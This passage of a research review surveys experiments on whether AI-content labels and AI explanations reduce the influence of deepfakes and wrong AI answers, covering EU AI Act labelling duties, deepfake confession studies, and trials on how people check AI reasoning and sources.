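
If this view is right, labels should change what people say about a picture's origin but do little to stop people who already support its message from sharing it. A label that followers can see should work better than a private notice to the poster, because it changes how the post makes the poster look. Labels should also protect viewers who would otherwise take the picture literally.

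Explaining how an AI system made a picture, or why it gave an answer, should have no effect on people who already know the picture or answer is false. They might even use the explanation as further material for their cause.

Prompting people to consider whether something is true should help those who share without thinking, but not those who already know it is false. Asking "would your followers think this really happened?" should do more, because a person can be indifferent to a picture's accuracy and still not want to deceive friends. Paying people for accurate answers should make expressive defenders drop the claim, at least in a survey.

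If this view is right, a detailed correction should stop people from claiming that "it happened" but leave the other two meanings intact, unless it also addresses the general claim. A correction from someone on the defender's own side should work better than the same words from an opponent, because accepting it would not mean changing sides.

Like the wishful-thinking view, this view predicts that viewers who know a stranger's deepfake confession is fake will ignore it completely, since they have no side to support. A political deepfake might still appear to influence viewers' answers, but paying them to be accurate should remove that influence. If the influence came from viewers still believing an explanation they had based on the fake video, payment should reduce it much less, because they would already be giving their honest opinion.

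## Do labels that say content is AI-made remove its influence?

Labelled deepfakes of strangers confessing are a good test of the four explanations. Only one of them, that people keep believing an account after the evidence for it is discredited, predicts that viewers will still hold the confession against the stranger when they know it is fake. The results also matter for policy, because lawmakers in the European Union, China and California have made labelling compulsory.

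### How labels reach viewers, and what Article 50 requires

The simplest label is a visible notice, such as the words "AI-generated" under a picture. To know when to show one, a platform relies on the person posting to declare the content, on its own detection software, or on marks that the AI system left in the file. These marks are mainly signed records and watermarks. A signed record lists the tool that made the file and any later edits. The tool adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and the check fails if someone alters the record or the picture. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words that people don't notice but a detector can find.

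A screenshot of AI-made content doesn't include its signed record, heavy editing can spoil a watermark, and some AI systems add no marks. A valid mark is therefore good evidence that AI made something, but a missing one is weak evidence that a person did.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure from both the companies that provide AI systems and the people and organisations that use them, whom the law calls deployers. Providers must put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate and design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as images, audio or video made or altered by AI that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed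 it or taken editorial control.

All of these duties are in force as of December 2026. Most began to apply on 2 August. An amending law deferred only a few, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that break the rules.

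Much of what people see online may still carry no label. The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, who may post a large share of the AI content on social media. The EU's Digital Services Act expects very large platforms to reduce serious risks and lists prominent marking as one optional way to do so. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive topics, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers also uploaded output carrying standard provenance marks from ten popular AI tools. Platforms labelled 61% of it and commonly stripped the marks after upload.

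### Confessions that never happened

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested what happens when viewers do see the label. They ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they filed their predictions and analysis plans before collecting data. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video that seemed to show John Carter, a fictional local government official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had filmed an actor and used software to replace his face with another man's.

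Before the video, some viewers read a specific warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Both warnings came with a short explanation of what a deepfake is. The control group watched the original footage with the noise of a slot machine covering the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, both on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

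The second experiment, with 275 people, had enough groups to measure the effect of each warning. Some participants saw the real, unaltered video, with or without a warning.

| Warning before the video | Guilt, fake video | Guilt, real video | Seen as deepfake, fake video | Seen as deepfake, real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
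| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 1.88 | 0.97 |

The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29, so the full effect of the fake confession was 2.14 − (−0.29), or 2.43 points. The specific warning lowered the rating by 1.52 points, which removed about 63% of the effect and left about 37%. The generic warning removed about 58%, even though it did not make people more likely to think this particular video was fake.

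These percentages are rough because only 34 people saw the fake video with the specific warning. The remaining 0.91 points have a margin of error of about 0.7 either way, so between just under a tenth and two thirds of the effect may have survived. But some influence also remained in the first experiment, which had 175 people. Viewers who read the specific warning averaged 0.87 for guilt, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also thought Carter less suitable for public office, so the fake confession affected a decision that someone might have to make about him.

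The video might still influence warned viewers because some of them do not believe the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at viewers who said the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said so, and their average guilt rating was the same 0.87. When asked to explain their answers, 28 of the 52 (54%) said Carter was guilty because of what the video showed. In the second experiment, 47 people who had read either warning called the fake video a deepfake, and 21 of them (45%) still relied on it to find Carter guilty. In the control groups, 10% to 12% found him guilty based on what they had seen.

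In the third experiment, in September 2024, 223 people in Britain watched a two-minute video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing to eating meat. Some saw a real video and others saw one generated entirely by AI. Viewers who read the specific warning before the fake averaged 1.04 when asked whether she had been seen eating a burger, compared with 2.00 for those who saw the real video without a warning. Of the 30 warned viewers who accepted that the video was fake, 15 still relied on it. The experiment had no control group, so it can't show what share of the effect the warning removed.

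Some of this remaining influence is reasonable. A viewer told that someone has "flagged" a video may think the flag could be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is 70% sure the video is fake. If it is real, she thinks Carter is 95% likely to be guilty. If it is fake, she thinks he is 5% likely to be guilty, the same as any other official. Her estimate should then be 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5%, or 32%. This is well above the 5% she would have given without the video, so even a perfect reasoner would think Carter's guilt more likely than the control group does.

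That argument does not cover the people who accepted that the video was fake and still found Carter guilty. With these numbers, anyone who thinks the video is more likely fake than real should think Carter is more likely innocent than guilty. About half of those who accepted the warning still found him guilty. The researchers coded one of the answers, "He admitted that he took the money", as relying on the video.

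A more serious difficulty, as Clark and Lewandowsky point out, is that Carter does not exist. Participants judged a fictional man by a video that was fake within the fiction. Film audiences judge a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction, and some participants may have treated the video the same way, as the researchers' method of telling them what Carter had done. Those participants would not have failed to discount false evidence. None of the written explanations showed this confusion, but Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule it out.

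### A witness who did not exist

A confession is unusually strong evidence, and viewers may find it hard to forget a man's face as he admits to a crime. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used weaker evidence and far more people, with 1,250 in Britain in each of two experiments.

Participants read a 399-word account of a fictional hit-and-run, in which a local politician, Christian Whittaker, complained that the road was dangerous. The control group read only this account. Everyone else also watched a deepfake in which a woman on a local podcast says she saw Whittaker at the wheel. Half of these viewers first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was therefore "likely to be false". In the first experiment, participants also described in their own words what they thought had happened, and the researchers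 counted how many named Whittaker as the driver.

The warning made people think the video was less reliable and more likely to be fake, and lowered their belief that Whittaker was guilty. But in both experiments, warned viewers still thought him significantly guiltier than the control group did. Each group had about 250 people, so chance is a much less plausible explanation than it was in the confession experiments.

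Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the warning stronger by making the witness less believable. In the first experiment, the witness spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners often trust foreign accents less. But British participants found the Indian-accented witness more reliable and less likely to be fake. The researchers suggest that people notice flaws in a computer-generated voice more easily when they know the accent well.

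The second experiment tested an open attack on the witness's character. A voiceover introduced her either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local doctor, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with old fraud convictions. Viewers who heard the second introduction thought Whittaker less guilty. But the warning had less effect on them, explaining about 1% of the variation in their guilt ratings, compared with about 6% among viewers told she was a respected doctor. Together, the warning and the character attack cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with a respected witness and no warning.

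One likely explanation is that both measures give viewers a reason to disregard what the woman says, so those who already distrust a convicted fraudster have less belief left for a warning to remove. Logically, the two reasons also don't strengthen each other, because if the video is fake, nobody saw anything and the witness's criminal record is irrelevant. Warned viewers also trusted the voiceover less, particularly when it praised the respected witness, so the warning may have cancelled the effect of that praise along with that of the accusation.

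Neither measure told people who had really been driving, and Spearing and colleagues attribute the remaining influence to this. People are told that a driver fled, the video identifies one, and the warning discredits that identification without offering another. This is the gap account of the continued-influence effect, and the same thing happened with the paint and gas in the warehouse experiments. Giving people another cause worked there. The equivalent here would be naming another driver, which neither experiment tried.

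### Why "made by AI" and "false" are different messages

The warning in the hit-and-run experiments told people that the video was a deepfake and that its content was likely false. Most real labels convey only the first. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* makes the general point that a source label identifies a category but gives no evidence about the thing itself. For example, a charity might illustrate a true report about floods with an AI-made picture, and a fraudster might attach a false claim to a real photograph.

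How much something's origin should matter depends on what kind of evidence it is. A video of a confession is evidence only if a camera recorded the event, so learning that AI made it removes its value as evidence. An argument for a policy is different because readers can check its facts and reasoning whoever wrote it. A chatbot's verdict on a quarrel is somewhere between the two, because users can check its reasons but also treat it as the opinion of an impartial judge.

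Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels that say content is AI-made with labels that say it is misleading. In two experiments, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing an AI-made picture that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. "False" lowered it by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, though only "Manipulated" had a significantly larger effect than "AI-generated". The most effective label in the second experiment, which said both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people, lowered belief by 0.34.

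The wording mattered more for what people planned to do. "AI-generated" alone had almost no effect on whether they would share, like or comment on the post, which matches what Gamage and colleagues found. In the first experiment, all the labels that did not mention AI made people less willing to share. Participants also said the "AI-generated" label had at least somewhat helped them judge whether the claim was true, although it contained no information about that. They evidently treated AI origin as a sign of falsehood.

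In these experiments that was a good guess, because all of the posts were misleading, so they can't show whether the same label would also lead people to reject true claims. No group judged the claims without seeing the posts, so the results show that belief fell but not how much influence the pictures still had. The falls of 0.14 to 0.34 standard deviations were modest, and labels may have less effect in an ordinary feed. Some participants said they did not notice the small banner at first, even with only one post to look at.

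Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no difference between the effects of labeling fake pictures "AI-generated" and labeling them "Misleading". In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real pictures and six with AI-made or AI-altered ones. In two of the three groups, a random half of the fakes carried a label. "AI-generated" lowered people's belief that the event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. The researchers suspect that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful, without thinking about the wording. But the text below "Misleading" also stated that AI had generated the media, so the labels differed less than their headings suggest.

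### Labels on written arguments

If an argument's origin has almost no bearing on how good it is, a label should have little effect on how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes or allowing imports of medicines. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

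The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people told who wrote the message, 92% believed what they were told, but being told made no significant difference to their opinions. Those who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

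The readers' response seems reasonable, though it is sometimes taken as proof that labels fail. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages and chosen policies on which few people had firm views. A reader who found the reasons convincing had no cause to reject them just because a machine had written them. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. Other studies have found that AI labels do reduce persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, especially compared with a human expert. According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, the label "AI-written" also weakened health messages, though strong arguments partly made up for it.

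A better test of a label is whether it helps people notice bad arguments. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans 32 comments on news stories about fairly neutral topics. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as claiming that something must be good because it is traditional. After reading a short introduction to fallacies, participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Each participant saw only one kind of source label. Regardless of the label, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

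| Label on the comments | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The labels had little effect on ratings of the sound comments. The AI label made people no more critical of the flawed comments than no label did, but people told that a human had written them were much less critical. People who saw either of the labels crediting mainly a human also spent about three minutes less on the task, which suggests that they checked less carefully. They were just as confident in their judgements as everyone else.

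Labels can therefore make people less careful about content that seems human-written. Certifying pictures or articles as human-made is useful against deepfakes, but readers may take the certificate as a sign of quality. The participants without labels may also have been unusually alert, because they had just read in the introduction that they should expect fallacies.

### What labels do to everything else

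When some AI pictures in a feed carry labels, people may assume that the rest are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it by comparing how people rated unlabelled pictures with and without labelled ones among them. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in the fakes that carried them by about 0.09 and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by about 0.02. When they analysed real and fake pictures separately, the increase was significant only for the real ones.

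Trusting unlabelled pictures a little more can be reasonable. In the experiment, six of the 12 pictures were fakes, but only three of the nine without labels were. The extra trust does harm when people see a fake that the platform missed. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their audit, and the experimental figures hold, belief would fall by 0.09 for the labelled third and rise by 0.02 for the rest. Average belief in deepfakes would still fall by nearly 0.02. Labelling would increase it only if platforms caught fewer than about one in six, though the effect on unlabelled pictures probably depends on how many labels people see.

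Labels may do more harm when applied to images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI-made images reduced belief in the false claims they illustrated. But it also made people more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims that came with labelled AI images.

AI labels can reduce trust in true content even without pictures. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that people doubted labeled headlines even when they were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. A newsroom that used AI only to tidy up its reporters' prose would lose as much trust as one that published invented stories, which gives it a reason not to disclose its use of AI.

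A false warning can also lead people to discount genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, viewers of the real video of Carter confessing gave an average guilt rating of 2.18 without a warning and 1.29 after a false warning that it was a deepfake. Compared with the control group, the false warning removed about 36% of the effect of a genuine confession. The generic warning, which was true, removed about 28%. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against generic warnings for this reason. In their third experiment, however, the false warning did not significantly change what people thought of the real video of Amelia Palmer, or whether they thought it was fake.

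Guilty people can exploit this by claiming that a real recording is a deepfake, an advantage legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Twitter posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in which the most common form of misinformation about deepfakes was calling real footage fake. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) warns that people could misuse tools for reporting unlabelled deepfakes in the same way, by making false allegations.

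General alarm about deepfakes may itself do some harm. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found no conclusive evidence that deepfakes are more persuasive than other kinds of falsehood. Many of the studies did not compare deepfakes with anything else, such as the same false claim in writing. If a written lie would have worked equally well, teaching people to doubt every video deprives them of a useful source of evidence and gives them little protection.

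### Which explanations fit

The influence that remained after a specific warning is hard to explain as wishful thinking or a show of loyalty. Participants in these experiments had no reason to hope that John Carter or Christian Whittaker was guilty, and neither man belonged to a side that participants could support or attack.

Sound reasoning explains more of the results. Readers can reasonably stay convinced by an argument after learning that AI wrote it, and reasonably put extra trust in unlabelled pictures. Some of the remaining suspicion of Carter and Whittaker is also reasonable, since a flag can be wrong. But sound reasoning does not explain why some viewers said that a video was fake and then cited it as their reason for a guilty verdict.

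The view that explanations outlast their evidence fits those viewers best, especially in its gap version. Viewers had to say whether someone was guilty, and only the fake video gave an account of events that settled the matter. But the experiments did not test this version's main prediction, that another explanation would remove the influence. They also measured beliefs within minutes, so they can't show whether the warnings would fade from memory. The fictional setting could instead explain the results of all the experiments. This view also doesn't easily explain why the generic warning lowered guilt ratings without making people think that the video was fake. The warning probably made them reluctant to judge anyone by a video at all.

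Few of these studies apply to people like Allan Brooks, because hardly any used content that participants wanted to believe. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that people did not feel strongly about, and Nahar and colleagues kept to neutral topics. The experiments on social media pictures included political ones, but their main results do not separate people who would have welcomed a picture from those who would have hated it. Clark and Lewandowsky cite earlier research in which people were worse at spotting a deepfake when they agreed with its content, so people may also be more likely to resist a label on a fake they welcome.

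A real politician could also be an easier case than a fictional one, because viewers know things about the person that contradict the video. Researchers could test this by showing a deepfake of a real politician to supporters and opponents, labeling it for a random half of each group, and asking an inferential question about the politician's conduct. They would need a control group from each camp, since opponents already think badly of the politician. If the label removed most of the video's effect among supporters but little among opponents, it would be evidence that people use labels to dismiss what they dislike. Similar results in both camps would mean that the influence remaining after labeling in laboratory studies has little to do with what people want to believe.

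## Do explanations help people see the error?

A label tells people where an answer came from and leaves them to judge whether it is right. Explanations are supposed to help them judge, since a reader who can see the reasoning might spot where it goes wrong. People use the word "explanation" for three different things, and whether one helps depends on which kind it is.

### Reasons, sources and certainty

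Most chatbots support their answers with reasons by default, but those reasons need not describe how the system reached the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine of them took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had worked out the answer. For a later experiment, the researchers obtained convincing explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

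A chatbot may also show sources, such as links or documents that the reader can compare with the answer. Or it may indicate how sure it is by giving a percentage, using words like "probably", or describing where the evidence conflicts.

One reply can contain a reason, a source and a confidence level. A chatbot might tell a man that his rash is harmless because it doesn't itch, link to a health service's page and add that it is 90% sure. He needs medical knowledge to check the reason, but he can check the link in a few minutes. He can't check the 90% from a single answer, because it is accurate only if the chatbot is right about nine times in ten when it gives that figure.

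### Flawed reasoning behind a verdict people share

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice bad reasoning. Each of 800 Americans saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, along with an AI system's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and put one error into the rest by removing a step the conclusion needed, making one step contradict another, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgements.

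When the reasoning contained a contradiction, 69% of people reported an error, and 66% did when it contained an invented detail. Only 39% reported an error when a step was missing, and 15.5% did when the reasoning was sound. Missing steps are hard to notice because readers have no written statement to object to, though some may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were also the most common error that Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six AI models.

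Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82) and less strongly, and negatively, with reporting an error (−0.45). The table separates verdicts that matched the original labellers' judgement of the scenarios, which most participants shared, from verdicts that went against it.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, usual verdict | Reported an error, opposite verdict | Trust, usual verdict | Trust, opposite verdict |
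|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People trusted a system that reached the usual verdict through contradictory reasoning more than one that reached the opposite verdict through sound reasoning. But each participant saw only one verdict, and someone who is confident about a moral question can reasonably doubt a system that gets it wrong.

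Disagreeing with a verdict made people much more likely to object to the reasoning behind it, but hardly any better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. In the table, 82% objected to a contradiction behind the opposite verdict and 55% to one behind the usual verdict. But people who rejected the verdict also objected far more often to sound reasoning (27% against 4%). Subtracting those false alarms leaves 55 points for the opposite verdict and 51 for the usual one. In the card experiment at Cornell, by contrast, students reasoned better about a rule that implied their own early death. They had a personal stake, which few people have in a stranger's behaviour.

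Explanations matter most when people like the answer, because a flaw in the reasoning is then the only thing that might make them doubt it. Yet nearly half of the people who were shown contradictory reasoning for the usual verdict reported nothing wrong. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who were shown sound reasoning (3.23), while those who noticed an error trusted it less (1.99). Part of that last difference may arise because distrustful people are more inclined to report errors.

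Fewer people reported an error when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5%) than when it used tentative words such as "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%). The wording barely affected agreement or trust. People probably notice even fewer errors outside an experiment, since nobody asks them to look.

### Good arguments for false headlines

An explanation can also make a false claim more believable than a bare verdict would. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After reading an AI system's feedback on each headline, participants could revise their rating. Some read only a verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also read a reason written by GPT-3, an early language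 model. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised belief by a further 0.32, so the verdict alone accounted for about two thirds of the total increase. With true headlines, a false explanation lowered belief by 0.72 points more than a wrong verdict did.

Readers' belief in false headlines depended partly on whether the explanations were logically valid. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be correct whenever everything in the explanation is true. Suppose a false headline says that a city has banned bicycles. "This is true because the council voted in March to remove bicycles from every street" is valid, even if no such vote took place. "This is true because many cyclists ignore red lights" is invalid, because cyclists could do that in a city with no ban. Belief in false headlines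 was 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones, which is about as much as explanations added on average. This suggests that readers examined the arguments to some extent. For true headlines that the system called false, validity made no significant difference.

Few personal qualities protected people from deceptive explanations. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

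Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations moved ratings more than honest ones. This may overstate how persuasive lies are, because honest feedback often confirms what a reader already thinks and leaves the rating little room to move. The researchers also selected the best of several explanations for each headline, though newer systems probably write better ones without selection. At the end, they told participants that some of the feedback had been deceptive but did not ask for new ratings, so we don't know how much of the added belief would have remained.

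### Links, contradictions and a question about Brazil

Kim and colleagues compared reasons with sources. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, with replies from a fictional AI system called Theta that was right half the time. Each reply contained a paragraph of reasons, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
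|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without reasons or links, people agreed more with the wrong ones than the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding reasons increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while adding links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

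Whether the reasons did harm overall depends on how often the system is right. With Theta right 50% of the time, people who saw only links answered 52.6% of questions correctly, compared with 47.7% for reasons alone and 44.5% for the bare answer. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 72.1% correctly with reasons alone and 69.2% with links alone. An explanation that simply makes people more trusting is useful when the system is nearly always right, but it also leads them to accept and defend the occasional wrong answer.

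Links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they had links but opened none. People chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still went along with the wrong answer. These links were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's sources.

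Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves and refute the answer. People still agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison is rough because the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

One of the three questions was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader can catch this error without looking anything up, because 213 million is just under half of 430 million.

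Small changes would make the same wrong answer much harder to catch. If Theta had put the continent's population at 300 million, Brazil's share would be 213/300, or 71%, and the conclusion would follow. A reader who checked the arithmetic would find it correct and could catch the error only by looking up the continent's population. Or Theta could have written that Brazil has 213 million people and is by far the largest country on the continent, so the answer is yes. Both claims about Brazil are true, so the reader would have to notice that the conclusion depends on the continent's total, which is missing.

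### Evidence on the same screen

People read sources far more when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw an AI system's verdict and its percentage certainty, and could open two documents in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third read only the verdict and percentage restated. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

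About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported relying on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and on the explanations in 51.8%. They used the system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, so they distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones much better than the people who asked Theta about Brazil.

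Explanations partly replaced reading the evidence. In the group without them, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. This did not lead to significantly more mistakes. People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time after an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% after an explanation of the certainty and 35.5% with no explanation. Each group had about 70 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The explanations quoted the documents, which let people compare the two, and some wrote that they had caught errors in the system's logic this way.

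The design made caution easy because participants could choose "do more research" without doing any, whereas a chatbot user who wants an answer tonight has to do the research. Warren and colleagues also left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A chatbot can supply made-up statistics as easily as real ones. Participants with more trust in the system relied less on the documents, though the correlation was small (−0.29), and reading the documents may itself have lowered their trust.

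The certainty percentages misled people. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right than the others, but participants, who had no way of knowing this, used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the others. The written explanations of certainty, which described where the evidence agreed or conflicted, did not significantly change how often people relied on the system, and some participants found them confusing.

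### Where the AI's reasons did help

The best evidence that explanations help comes from logic questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and paid them for each correct answer. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. One group of 20 saw only ChatGPT-5's answers, another also saw its reasons, a third saw explanations by human experts, and a fourth saw the probability ChatGPT-5 assigned to each option.

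| Students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and experts' reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the AI's reasons followed it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. They were also the only group to outscore the AI, which got 60%. The probabilities were little help because ChatGPT-5 was often highly confident in its wrong answers.

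The rise in corrections is less certain than the rise in overall accuracy. Each group saw 80 wrong answers in total. The group given the AI's reasons corrected 38 of them, still less than half, and the group without reasons corrected 22. That difference of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of at least 15 points. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections and for overall accuracy, probably by mistake, so their significance test for corrections is hard to rely on.

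The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. Among 100 students, those who read an AI's reasons corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences among the groups were not quite significant. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0%, then 49.8%, then 48.8%. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve at that step.

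The most likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of the explanation against the passage and see where it fails. Checking a verbal description of rotating shapes against a picture is much harder. But the studies also used different AI models, whose explanations may have differed in quality, so the cause remains uncertain.

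### When an explanation exposes an error and when it lends credit

Most of these results fit the rule that explanations help people find errors when people are able and willing to check the steps, and otherwise make the answer more believable whether or not it is right. The students answering LSAT questions could check the steps and earned money for each right answer. Warren's participants had the documents in front of them. But most of Theta's users knew nothing about the topic and didn't open the links, and readers of the false headlines could test an explanation's logic but had to trust its facts.

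The rule also explains the effect of length. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A longer explanation contains more to check, and most readers take length as a sign that the answer is right.

People can miss an error even when they are able to check the answer. Dividing 213 by 430 is easy, but most people accepted the answer about Brazil or others like it. People can also distrust an answer without checking it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer before seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in about a third of the cases where it was wrong and kept their own answer in about half of the cases where it was right. People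 with experience of AI were misled less often but also rejected more good advice.

Having an AI system argue against its own answer can make the answer easier to check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers that were right half the time. One-sided explanations and step-by-step reasoning made people accept more of the answers as correct, while explanations that gave reasons for and against produced the least misplaced trust. The counterargument gives readers an objection they would otherwise have to think of themselves, as they must when an explanation leaves out a step. However, in the common-sense experiment by Palta and colleagues, AI-written arguments on both sides also made correct answers seem less plausible.

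### What this means for why people defend outputs

The results give some support to the idea that people reason soundly from a source they trust too much. If they do, reasons a user can't check should make right and wrong answers equally convincing. In the Theta experiment, such reasons raised agreement with both, but by 11 points for right answers and about 5 for wrong ones. Readers who discount illogical explanations of false headlines are also behaving sensibly. Accepting an answer that its own figures refute is harder to defend as sound reasoning.

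On the wishful-thinking view, people should accept the reasoning behind a conclusion they like with little scrutiny. Park's participants did object less when they agreed with the verdict, but that reflected a general reluctance to object, and agreeing with a verdict is different from hoping it is true. If explanations outlast their evidence, a wrong answer should be harder to correct when it came with reasons. None of these studies tested that, which would require telling people the answer was wrong and then asking them again. The experiments also didn't test whether people endorse outputs they know are false to impress others, because no participant had an audience.

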